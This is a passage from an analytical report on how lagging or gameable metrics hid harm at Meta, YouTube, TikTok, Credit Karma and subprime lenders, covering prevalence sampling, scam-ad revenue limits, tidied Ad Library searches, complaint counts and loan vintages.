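This assumes violations are spread at random. If they all go to a tenth of users, those people will see about ten each week and everyone else will see none. The published figure would be 0.05% either way. Dobi and colleagues suggest adding a measure they call user reach, the share of a day's users who saw at least one violation, but they leave the details to future work.

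Prevalence can also fall without anyone seeing less harmful content. Suppose a better-tuned feed gets the same user to scroll through 4,000 posts a week, of which, on average, one still breaks the rules. Prevalence halves to 0.025%, while the chance of seeing a violation stays at 63%. A company that optimizes for engagement could improve its safety figure just by adding harmless views.

Instagram's bullying figures show how much prevalence can differ from users' experience. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (Bickert, 2022) gives a prevalence of 0.04 to 0.05%, or four to five views in 10,000. A year earlier, about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 said in the BEEF survey that they had been bullied in the past week. When someone reads a cruel comment about themselves once, it counts as one view, the same as when a stranger glances at an insult, and it is only one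 of the thousands of views that person has that week.

According to the company's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta's estimate of the prevalence of bullying counts only cases that a reviewer can recognise without further context. A classmate's joke about an incident at school would probably look harmless to a reviewer, so the estimate leaves out much of what teenagers would call bullying.

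### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube calls its version of prevalence the violative view rate. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that the company samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and calculates the share of views that went to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. YouTube has measured the rate since 2017 but first published it in April 2021, in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. The rate was 0.16 to 0.18% in the last quarter of 2020. YouTube (2021) reports that this was more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017, which puts the earlier rate above 0.5%. It credits the drop to investment in machine learning.

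The case counts as caught and acted on, though the evidence comes from the company and nobody outside could see the higher rates while they lasted. Google also hired the statistician Arnold Barnett to review the method, and he found it "thoroughly sensible" (*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, 2021). His review is reassuring about the sampling, but even a sound sample doesn't count harms that the rules leave out.

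### What got through TikTok's reviews

TikTok's internal "leakage" rates became public by accident. In October 2024, 14 attorneys general sued the company and blacked out its confidential material in their complaints. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) recount in *States probed TikTok for years* that reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read the blacked-out passages in Kentucky's complaint by copying and pasting them. A judge then sealed the whole complaint.

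The Kentucky Attorney General (2024) defines leakage as the percentage of violating content that TikTok does not moderate or remove. This avoids the flaw in the proactive rate, because the total includes the missed content. The complaint doesn't give the sample sizes, so the last column shows the smallest sample that would produce each percentage.

| TikTok's category | Leakage rate | Smallest possible count |
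|---|---|---|
| Normalization of pedophilia | 35.71% | 5 of 14 |
| Minor sexual solicitation | 33.33% | 1 of 3 |
| Minor physical abuse | 39.13% | 9 of 23 |
| Leading minors off platform | 30.36% | 17 of 56 |
| Glorification of minor sexual assault | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| Fetishizing minors | 100% | 1 of 1 |

The real samples could be any multiple of these, but large samples rarely produce figures as round as 50% and 100%, so some were probably tiny. If the first rate came from 14 random items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 61%. Even 16% would be bad for content of this kind. The complaint also omits how staff found the violations they counted and whether they weighted videos by views.

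The design of TikTok's review process explains some of what moderation misses. Software checks videos first, and human moderators look at a video only after it reaches a certain number of views. A later round, which applies some of the rules on sexualized content, typically starts at around 12,000 views. In an internal study, suicide and self-harm videos that had passed both rounds of human review averaged 75,370 views before TikTok removed them. Moderators reviewed 0.25% of comments, although 42% of users post only comments.

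TikTok told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that 99% of the content it removes for breaking its rules has fewer than 10,000 views when it is removed (*Internal TikTok documents reveal moderation failures and concerns*). That figure covers only removed content. TikTok's own staff had made the same objection in an internal document, calling the company's moderation metrics "largely misleading" because they "do not account for the content that we miss". TikTok says the complaint selects misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context.

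The leakage rates are undated, though RTÉ found that some dated documents in the filing were from as recently as May 2022. The complaint accuses TikTok of keeping the rates from the public, but its account of them doesn't mention any decision managers made in response. We can't tell whether managers saw the rates and disregarded them, or the rates never reached anyone with the power to act.

Massachusetts has made a similar allegation, contrasting TikTok's high public removal rates with its internal leakage, according to Hunton's *Massachusetts AG Unveils Internal TikTok Documents in Lawsuit*. State AG Report's *TikTok Can’t Scroll Past Kentucky’s Lawsuit* reports that the Scott Circuit Court (2026) refused to dismiss Kentucky's case in an order entered on February 20. The order lets the claims proceed without deciding whether the figures are right.

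### Tests from outside

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how Instagram responds to users' reports. Between January 14 and February 17, 2026, its analysts anonymously reported 150 accounts and 103 posts linked to white supremacists, supporters of terrorist organisations and sellers of extremist merchandise, and gave Instagram two weeks to respond to each report. ADL's *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub* reports that Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and eight of the posts, about 7% of the 253 items. For 20 accounts, Instagram replied that its review team was busy with more severe cases. The ADL's categories overlap, so its counts of 11 accounts removed, 139 acknowledged but left up and 20 unanswered add up to 170, although it reported only 150 accounts.

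The analysts chose these items because they considered them hateful or extremist, so the result can't show how common such content is on Instagram. It also can't show what share Instagram removes, because the analysts couldn't report anything the company had already taken down. The ADL blames policy changes that Meta made in January 2025, but it gives no results from the same test before then.

The test does provide evidence about whether reporting a post achieves anything, which prevalence doesn't measure. This matters more now that Meta relies mainly on users to report less severe violations. A popular post can also have far too few views to noticeably affect prevalence. One of the reels the ADL describes had 2.7 million views, which would be 0.0003% of a trillion views.

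A before-and-after comparison can give better evidence of the policy change's effects. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. AFP's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled. The new rules may be the cause, but a new president also took office that January, and political anger may have grown for other reasons.

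Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not rise during 2025. Its reports treat threats of violence as a separate category, so this doesn't answer the main finding. The prevalence figure for threats might not have shown the change either, because Meta publishes only two decimal places. If these comments made up 0.01% of all views and the share containing threats rose from 1% to 4%, overall prevalence would rise by only 0.0003 percentage points.

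Outsiders can also run a fixed set of searches on a platform and label the results. *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content*, from CSMR, a University of Michigan centre, distinguishes this method from collecting people's actual feeds and from drawing a random sample of all content, perhaps weighted by views. A search test shows how easily someone can find harmful material by searching for it. Only the other two methods come close to showing what people see without searching, and a random sample of all content is hard to draw without the company's help.

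### Meta's reports since January 2025

In January 2025, Meta ended its US fact-checking programme, relaxed some of its speech rules and limited its automated filters to illegal content and severe violations. Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company would "catch less bad stuff" but said it would also wrongly remove fewer posts. Meta's first quarterly report after the change showed a higher prevalence of violent content and bullying on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, while Meta said that its moderation mistakes had halved. The company kept the new policy, so the case belongs under "seen and overruled", although Meta had announced the trade-off in advance.

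For hateful conduct, Meta still publishes prevalence, the proactive rate, appeals, restored posts and the amount of content it acted on, but it now reports twice a year instead of quarterly. To track wrongful enforcement, it has added precision, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of the content it acted on that broke the rules. In the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in 12 was a mistake. Precision is a useful check on overzealous moderation, but like the proactive rate, it doesn't measure what the company missed.

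The prevalence figures have become harder to compare over time. The range for violent and graphic content on Facebook began at 0.06% before the policy change and had reached 0.20 to 0.21% by the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rises largely to better reviewer training and new workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to events in the world. Either explanation may be correct, but outsiders can't check how much of the increase was real.

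In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would help measure prevalence from the next reports onward. In the next enforcement report, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta changed how it enforced the rule and how it measured violations at about the same time, so part of the drop could come from the new measurement. Labelling one sample with both the old and new methods, and publishing both results, would show whether it did.

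### Harm that breaks no rule

The main weakness of the sample is that reviewers count only what the written rules define as a violation. When YouTube tightened its rules on gambling content in early 2025, its violative view rate rose slightly, as YouTube notes in its list of reporting changes. This could happen even if people watched no more gambling videos than before. Looser rules can lower the measured rate. After Meta relaxed its restrictions on speech about gender and sexual identity, reviewers could pass posts that they would have counted as violations a month earlier. Steady prevalence in 2025 is therefore compatible with a rise in posts that the old rules defined as hate speech.

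A company's internal rules sometimes differ from its public ones. The Kentucky complaint quotes an internal TikTok policy that allowed videos of dangerous driving, although the public guidelines prohibited them. TikTok only kept such videos out of personal feeds and notifications. A reviewer who followed the internal policy would find no violation in a video that TikTok had told parents it prohibited.

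At Pinterest, experts who check the labeller's false alarms rarely find harmless content. Dobi and colleagues say that most of it is borderline under the policy, and that a measure inflated by such material "still tracks degraded user experience". Pinterest nevertheless treats these items as errors and rewrites the labelling instructions to exclude them, so that the metric matches the written policy. This keeps the figures consistent, but Facebook users had rated borderline content as just as harmful as violations, so the correction removes some evidence of harm from the metric.

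A company could keep that information by having reviewers add a second label to content that is allowed but seems harmful. This would take little extra work because reviewers are already looking at each item, and more frequent use of the label could show that a ranking change was rewarding borderline posts. The label wouldn't help with harm that isn't visible in the content, such as an ordinary-looking advertisement for a product that never arrives.

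## Complaints, fraud scores and unusual patterns in company records

A buyer whose product never arrives may complain, even if a reviewer saw nothing wrong with the ad. Companies also keep records that outsiders rarely see, such as the risk scores their software gives to advertisers and the logs of who invited whom to a group. Because companies already collect these complaints and records, using them as warnings takes little extra work, and they are available almost immediately.

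The fullest account of what a company did with such records concerns scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters published it in November and December 2025, drawing on four years of internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles in full.

### A hundred thousand reports a week

In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem of bad "user experience". Staff noted a "lack of investment" in software to detect scams. Meta told them to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because the impersonation upset public figures and advertisers. An analysis that year found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Low-quality products aren't necessarily fraudulent, so the share of scammers may have been well below 70%. Meta says it routinely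 disables such accounts, some on the day they open.

Safety staff estimated that by 2023 users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. The company hoped to reduce that share to no more than 75% in future. The reports concerned messages, not ads, so they can't show how common scam ads were, but they do show how little weight Meta gave to complaints. Around the same time, Meta laid off the whole team that handled advertisers' concerns about misuse of their brands, and told safety staff to merely "keep the lights on". Meta says it has since substantially expanded the staff who work on scam ads.

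In one case, Meta left a hacked account online despite weeks of complaints, and several people lost money. In October 2024 a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. She reported it to Meta right away, and did so several times, and asked her friends to report it too. About a month later, a former army officer who had once worked with her called to say he had lost C$40,000. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline. By then, at least four other military colleagues had also lost money. Meta declined to comment.

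### A fraud score that led to a ban only at 95%

Meta uses software to estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to Reuters, it bans an advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. If the estimates are accurate, Meta would not ban any of a thousand advertisers with a score of 80%, though about 800 of them would be fraudsters.

Any threshold implies a judgement about which mistake is worse. Let p be the estimated probability of fraud, H the harm done by leaving a fraudster in place, and C the cost of banning an honest advertiser. A ban does more good than harm when

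p × H > (1 − p) × C

At p = 0.95 the two sides are equal when C is 19 times H, so the threshold makes sense only if wrongly banning an honest business is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster carry on. Some caution is reasonable, because a ban could ruin a small shop that finds its customers on Facebook. But a factor of 19 is hard to defend when a single scam can take someone's savings, unless the company also counts losing the fraudster's fees as a cost of the ban.

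The ad system treats a click as a sign of interest, so users who click on one scam ad are likely to see more of them. This made matters worse for the people most at risk. Clicks are a poor proxy for what people want when they have been deceived.

Advertisers could also keep running ads long after Meta first caught them. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes. Meta's written rules also didn't cover many scams. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, and staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, they wrote, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

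In 2024 Meta also began to use scores below 95%, making suspected fraudsters pay more to win ad auctions. Staff called this measure "penalty bids". Reuters doesn't give the formula, but a simplified example shows the effect. Suppose a shoe shop bids $6, a suspected scammer bids $10, and the winner pays just enough to beat the other bid. Without a penalty, the scammer wins and pays about $6. If Meta counts the scammer's bid at half its value, $10 becomes $5 and the shop wins. A scammer who bids $14 still wins, because the bid counts as $7, but pays about $12 instead of $6.

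Meta thus sells fewer scam ads but earns more from each one. Its spokesman Andy Stone said tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall, which suggests the penalty was not a way to make money. The penalty is weakest against the scammers who take the most from each victim, because they can best afford the higher price. Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices, but it kept the company as a customer and charged it more. Meta says it later cut ties with the company but has not said when.

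### A limit on what enforcement could cost

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which showed clear signs of fraud, and that these earned Meta about $7 billion a year, or roughly an eighth of a cent per view.

That October, executives presented Zuckerberg with what they called a moderate approach, in which Meta would concentrate on countries where it expected regulators to act soon instead of cracking down everywhere at once. After the meeting, executives decided to reduce the 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. According to a document from November 2024, Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those that impersonate a brand or a public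 figure. Staff expected this revenue to exceed the cost of any settlement with regulators, and another document gives the likely fines as up to $1 billion. The November document also records that Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denies that this is company policy.

In February 2025 Meta told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take any action that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million for the first half of the year. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The limit included revenue from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake.

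The limit was less than 4% of what Meta earned in six months from the legally riskiest scam ads. It may have been looser than that suggests, because another advertiser usually buys the space when Meta removes an ad, so Meta loses only the difference between the two prices. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager's message reads like an instruction, wherever the figure came from.

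In the same year an employee began issuing a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams in the previous week. Colleagues praised it. More than six months after one report, Reuters checked five accounts named in it and found two still live, one of them running ads for unlicensed online casinos. Meta removed both after Reuters asked about them. The complaints had identified the advertisers correctly, but the employee who compiled them apparently had no power to close the accounts.

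### From 19% to 9% and back to 16%

Meta had already found that it could cut scam ads quickly. It earned $18.4 billion in 2024 from Chinese advertisers, who use it to reach people abroad because China blocks Facebook and Instagram. Meta calculated that about 19% of this revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. In April 2024 staff told the leaders of its safety operations that the company needed "significant investment to reduce growing harm". Meta set up a team for China, and the share fell to 9% in the second half of the year.

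According to a document quoted by Reuters, the team was "asked to pause" in late 2024 after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on verifying new Chinese ad agencies. The newly verified agencies brought in ads worth $240 million a year, half of which broke the rules. By mid-2025, the share of Chinese revenue from banned ads had climbed back to about 16%.

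The share of revenue from banned ads can rise because honest advertisers leave, which could explain part of the rebound. Shein and Temu, two large retailers that Meta didn't consider part of the fraud problem, were spending $17 million a day between them in 2024, about a third of the Chinese total. Even if both had stopped advertising, the share would have risen from 9% to only about 14%. Some of the rise must therefore have come from more banned ads or from other honest advertisers leaving, and staff did record a spike in violations in May 2025.

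During that spike they examined 800 advertising accounts that had produced $28 million in rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with special protection, whose ads Meta normally left running until a person had checked them, which could take days. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind the accounts, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the $28 million, but first wanted to check that the staff in charge of ad growth wouldn't object. Stone said that the figures weren't final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

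He also said that the China team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes him as saying that the pivot was an instruction to teams to "redouble efforts" against scams globally, not just in particular markets. That may be true of the instruction, but in February 2025 managers wrote that they would no longer try to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world, and would merely "maintain the % of global harm". Stone later described this as a choice to put resources into the most serious harms worldwide. The share halved while the team worked on it and rose after the team disbanded. There was no control group, so other causes could have contributed to both changes, but the pattern is still good evidence that Meta had the means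 to reduce the harm.

### Meta's replies, and why fewer complaints may not mean fewer scams

Meta told Reuters that the documents give a "selective view". Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. The estimate was broad and made in a hurry, so it could easily be too high, but executives trusted it enough to set targets from it for the next three years.

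Stone's strongest evidence of improvement was that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. He added that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. A removal count can rise simply because scammers submit more ads. The fall in reports is better evidence, but it depends on three things:

reports = scam ads seen × share that people recognise × share of those that people report

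Reports would fall by 58% if people saw 58% fewer scam ads, but also if they saw the same number and recognised only 42% as many as before, for example because the fake celebrity videos had become more convincing. People also stop reporting when their reports lead to no action. Meta could show whether people saw fewer scam ads by publishing the share of ad views that were scams, measured from a random sample in the same way before and after the change.

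In February 2026, the Stop Scams Caucus (2026) in the US House of Representatives requested a related figure, Meta's yearly response rate to user complaints about fraud, scams and hacked accounts since 2020. The yearly rates would show whether the 96% in 2023 was exceptionally bad or normal.

### Lawsuits while revenue kept rising

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam ads in December 2025, and the Consumer Federation of America followed in April 2026. Wagner (2026) reports in *Santa Clara County is suing Meta* that the California county accused the company in May of profiting from "billions of scam advertisements". On October 22, Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* that the state draws on the Reuters documents in its complaint and objects to Meta's practice of charging suspected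 fraudsters more instead of blocking them.

Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge dismissed a proposed class action against Meta in June because federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state claims. The ruling didn't depend on what Meta knew. In another case, Meta argues that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Meta also points to its work with police. In October, its *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) announced an operation against West African scam networks with 14 other technology companies and law enforcement from ten countries.

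On December 3, 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had not met its duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. GeekRadar's *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads* (2026) says the findings concern how Meta assesses the risk of scam ads and limits people's exposure to them. According to Abdullahi's *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers better and make reporting easier.

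None of this has yet hurt Meta's revenue, its main lagging metric, and Meta could not have detected the scams from revenue or retention. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* that revenue rose by 26% to nearly $65 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to an internal memo cited by the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz, users distrusted Meta but kept logging in. Rijo (2026) relates this to the steady growth in ad sales in *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC*.

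Outside measures had changed much earlier. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. The earliest dated signal, the 2022 analysis of new advertisers, came only a short time before those losses at best, and about three years or more before the first government lawsuit. The case belongs under "seen and overruled" because, although Meta took some steps, including penalty bids, its leaders knew the estimates, chose slow targets and ended the one effort that had halved the problem.

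### Clean search results in Japan

Regulators could look for scams themselves in Meta's Ad Library, which since 2018 has let anyone search the ads on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. In 2024 Japanese officials were considering whether to make Meta verify every advertiser's identity, and they searched the library to see how many scams turned up. Meta's staff called these searches a "simple test" of the company's work against scams.

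According to Reuters, staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to look for fraudulent ads. They ran these searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They described the aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator, Fumiaki Kobayashi, told a local outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rule, though the published documents can't show that the clean-up was the reason.

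Meta says this is not misleading, because staff removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Stone added that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platform. He is right about the deleted ads, and the people who would have seen them were better off. But suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and regulators' usual keyword searches return 500 of them. If staff delete those 500, the same searches will return none while 95% of the scam ads keep running.

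The searches were a fair indicator of fraud as long as Meta treated the ads they found like any others. Once Meta knew that officials relied on them, it could clean up the search results far more cheaply than it could reduce the fraud itself. This is Goodhart's law again, except that people outside the company set the target. Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" and built keyword lists for each country based on what regulators might search for. It also set the ad library to rerun its fraud checks on every ad that a search returned. These checks catch some scams, but they also mean that an outsider's search for fraud removes some of it from the results.

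A national count can mislead regulators even when it is accurate. After Taiwan required platforms to verify all advertisers, its digital ministry recorded a 96% drop in investment scam ads. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in such markets by only up to 29%, though Taiwan had also introduced other measures. Meta also found in experiments that its system showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. "This would go for harm as well," staff noted. Taiwan's regulator would therefore see a success while regulators in a neighbouring market saw an unexplained rise in fraud.

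Outsiders can avoid being misled by a tidied ad library if they change their searches often or demand a random sample of ads weighted by views. They can also submit an ad themselves. In November 2025, Horwitz paid agencies to run an ad that asked people whether they wanted a return of 10% a week, and more than 20,000 users saw it. One ad can't show how common scams are, but Meta couldn't prepare for this test by tidying its library.

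### Credit Karma's "pre-approved" cards

Complaints can also reveal that an A/B test chose the wrong winner. Credit Karma gives people tools to track their credit scores and markets other companies' credit cards to them. *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022), a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, alleges that from at least February 2018 to April 2021 the company told members they were "pre-approved" for cards when the card companies had not approved anyone. For many of these offers, the card companies refused almost a third of applicants. Applying usually triggered a check that could lower the applicant's credit score, so some of those refused ended up worse off than if they had never seen the offer.

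Credit Karma had found in tests that "pre-approved" drew more clicks than telling members they had "Excellent" odds of approval, and staff attributed the gain to the "certainty" it gave people. In an invented example, 1,000 people see "Excellent odds", 100 apply and 25 are refused. Another 1,000 see "pre-approved", 140 apply and 44 are refused. The test can look like a complete success because clicks, applications and new cards all go up, as does anything the company earns from them. But the number of people who damage their credit score without getting a card also rises, by 76%, and a test that records only clicks doesn't measure this. A guardrail metric for refusals would have shown the problem as soon as the card companies replied.

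Credit Karma's customer support had evidence that its "pre-approved" offers were misleading people. Its training material listed "I was declined for a pre-approved credit card offer" among the questions that staff should expect. According to the FTC, the company received numerous complaints from people who felt misled. One support worker agreed with a customer that being told you are pre-approved should mean that you are, and wrote that if all you have is a good chance, "then we should call it that".

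Credit Karma paid $3 million to settle with the FTC. According to Star-Telegram's *More than $2.5M in refunds sent* (2024), its chief legal officer said that the company "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, which concerned terms it no longer used, and had settled to avoid disruption. The case never went to trial, so no court tested the FTC's allegations.

A company puts a question in its training material only when it expects staff to hear it often, so somebody at Credit Karma had noticed the pattern and prepared an answer. If the managers responsible for the ads also knew, as the FTC alleges, the case belongs under "seen and overruled". But the complaint gives no date for the training material and doesn't name a manager who read the support worker's reply. The warning may have stayed in the support department, which would fit "recorded but unread" better. Without a date, the lead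 time is also unknown.

### How much a count of complaints can show

The FTC's figures on Credit Karma's "pre-approved" offers show how unreliable complaint totals are. The FTC received roughly 30 complaints about the offers in the five years before it announced its action in September 2022, and nearly 900 in the five months afterwards. The announcement raised the monthly rate about 360-fold, even though the company said it was no longer using the wording by then. The FTC later notified 497,425 people who might be owed money, of whom about one in 16,600 had complained before the announcement. It sent about $50 each to the 50,994 people who filed valid claims.

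A regulator would not have seen many complaints, but Credit Karma was better placed to see them because people who feel cheated usually contact the business first. The company heard from enough of them to write guidance for its staff.

People who complain are also an unusual group, because they have recognised that something is wrong, know where to report it and think it worth the trouble. Someone who reports a fake investment ad was probably never going to lose money to it, while someone who believes the ad has no reason to complain until the money is gone. As Béjar told Zuckerberg in 2021, only 1% of people with a bad experience on Instagram reported it. If that share is much lower among older people or speakers of some languages, a ranking by complaints will miss the scams aimed at them. A ranking like the "Scammiest Scammer" list also favours large advertisers, who may top it just because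 more people see their ads. Complaints per thousand views would be a fairer measure.

Comparisons over time are safer, but only while the reporting process stays the same. According to GeekRadar, on November 30, 2026, the European Commission bound Meta to its commitment to let EU users report illegal content in two clicks. Reports in Europe will probably rise as a result, even if fraud doesn't.

Reading 100,000 valid reports a week, at two minutes each, would keep about 80 people busy full-time, and they would also have to sort through the invalid ones. A company has to read every report if it wants to help each person, but a random sample is enough for a warning. Reading 1,000 random reports a week would show the share that concern a particular kind of scam to within about three percentage points. By sampling its reports in 2023, Meta could have learned which scams were growing even if it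 ignored most of them.

Discarding complaints does a company no visible harm in the short term. Banning an advertiser reduces that week's revenue, but ignoring a complaint doesn't change any chart that executives watch. Facebook's hate-speech statistics even improved when it handled fewer complaints. A team that wants complaints to affect decisions therefore needs to agree on a rule in advance, such as closing the account of any advertiser whose rate of confirmed complaints exceeds a set limit, however much that advertiser spends.

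### "Stop the Steal" and the invitation logs

Behaviour that looks odd when someone adds it up can be a warning even if nobody has complained. In April 2021 BuzzFeed News published the full text of an internal Facebook study of "Stop the Steal", the movement that denied the result of the 2020 US presidential election. A task force on harmful networks had written the study after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

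The first "Stop the Steal" group appeared on election night. Facebook staff flagged it because its comments contained a lot of hate and incitement to violence. The company disabled the group and opened an investigation, but new groups quickly replaced it. At their peak, these groups made up almost all of the fastest-growing groups on Facebook. Invitations brought in 67% of the people who joined, and 0.3% of the inviters sent 30% of the invitations. In the largest group, 137 members had each invited about 500 people or more, and 88 of those members were administrators of other "Stop the Steal" groups.

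Facebook had already seen a few very active inviters quickly build harmful groups that opposed quarantine during the pandemic. In response, it had capped invitations at 100 per person per day, but one person could still invite 500 people in five days. While "Stop the Steal" was growing, Facebook added a limit of 30 invitations per hour for some users who were adding new friends to new groups. The authors acknowledge that the groups still grew substantially.

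The investigators blame the way Facebook judged the groups. Staff assessed each one separately and could remove it only when its own violations passed a threshold. Most individual posts and comments broke no rule. Nobody was responsible for asking whether hundreds of groups with shared administrators and the same slogan amounted to one organisation. Early on, the investigators weren't sure that anyone was coordinating them. Michigan Public (2021) adds that the groups grew faster than Facebook could keep up with, just as insiders were relieved that election night had passed without unrest.

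The logs recorded the pattern for nine weeks before the attack. Staff escalated the first group on the first night, and someone noticed enough of the invitation problem to tighten the limits. But staff pieced together the full pattern only after the attack, so the network as a whole is best described as "recorded but unread". The study can't establish how much the groups contributed to the attack.

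It is also hard to know how useful the signal would have been in advance. The authors note that a democratic movement or an advertising campaign may recruit in the same way, and mention Pantsuit Nation, a huge group that grew just as suddenly around the 2016 election. A third of "Stop the Steal" members joined without an invitation, and 82% of inviters invited fewer than ten people. The study gives no comparable figures for harmless groups that grew fast, so nobody can calculate how many false alarms a rule based on invitations would have raised. The authors recommend combining fast growth with the rate of hate and incitement, which should reduce false alarms.

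Facebook soon tried this on another movement, Patriot Party, which had begun to recruit from the same people. When many users joined a group right after Facebook had disabled another one, staff limited the new group's features. Patriot Party never grew as large as "Stop the Steal". The authors credit what they had learned from the earlier movement, but they also report that many of its leaders didn't want to break with the Republican Party. Only 6.5% of the members of the Patriot Party groups that Facebook acted against came from "Stop the Steal" groups it had acted against, so the new movement may have stayed small partly because few people wanted to join it.

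## Loan records that showed credit models failing before defaults rose

Unlike complaints, payment records don't depend on anyone noticing a problem and reporting it, because the lender records when each borrower pays. But the share of all loans in default, the simplest summary of those records, is a lagging metric that can stay flat while each year's new loans get worse. This happened in the United States before 2007, when lenders made many more subprime mortgages, which go to people with weak credit histories. Lenders and investment banks had several earlier signals in their files.

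### How growth hides bad loans

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. To build one, a lender takes old loans whose outcome it knows, looks at what it knew about each borrower at the start, and fits a model that gives each fact a weight:

log(odds of default) = a + b₁ × missed payments + b₂ × existing debt + …

The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. The lender then converts these odds to a score, for example on a scale where every 20 extra points halve the odds. If borrowers who score 620 have odds of 1 to 20 (a 4.8% probability of default), those who score 600 have odds of 1 to 10 (9.1%).

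These percentages hold only while new borrowers behave like earlier ones with the same score. A score can also be a poor proxy for the ability to repay a particular loan, because someone can pay every bill on time and still earn too little for the mortgage they want. Staff at Washington Mutual (WaMu), a large savings bank that failed in 2008, apparently relied on credit scores instead of checking incomes, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

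Most defaults come months or years after the loan is made, so a fast-growing lender always has many loans that are too young to have gone bad. Lenders can correct for this by grouping loans by vintage, the period in which they were made, and following each group as it ages. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans in its first year, 2,000 in its second and 4,000 in its third, then stops. In the year after they are made, 4% of the first group default, 5% of the second and 6% of the third, and nobody repays early.

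| Year | New loans | All loans so far | Defaults this year | Default rate, whole book | Default rate, last year's vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | – |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 40 | 1.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 100 | 1.4% | 5% |
| 4 | 0 | 7,000 | 240 | 3.4% | 6% |

Each vintage was worse than the one before, but the rate for the whole book barely moved in year 3 because 4,000 new loans diluted it. The rate more than doubled in year 4, when the lender had stopped making loans. Someone who watched only the whole book would conclude that something went wrong that year.

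The vintage figures showed a problem in year 3, when the second year's loans turned out worse than the first year's. But by the end of year 3 the lender had already made the 4,000 worst loans, so it needed a faster measure.

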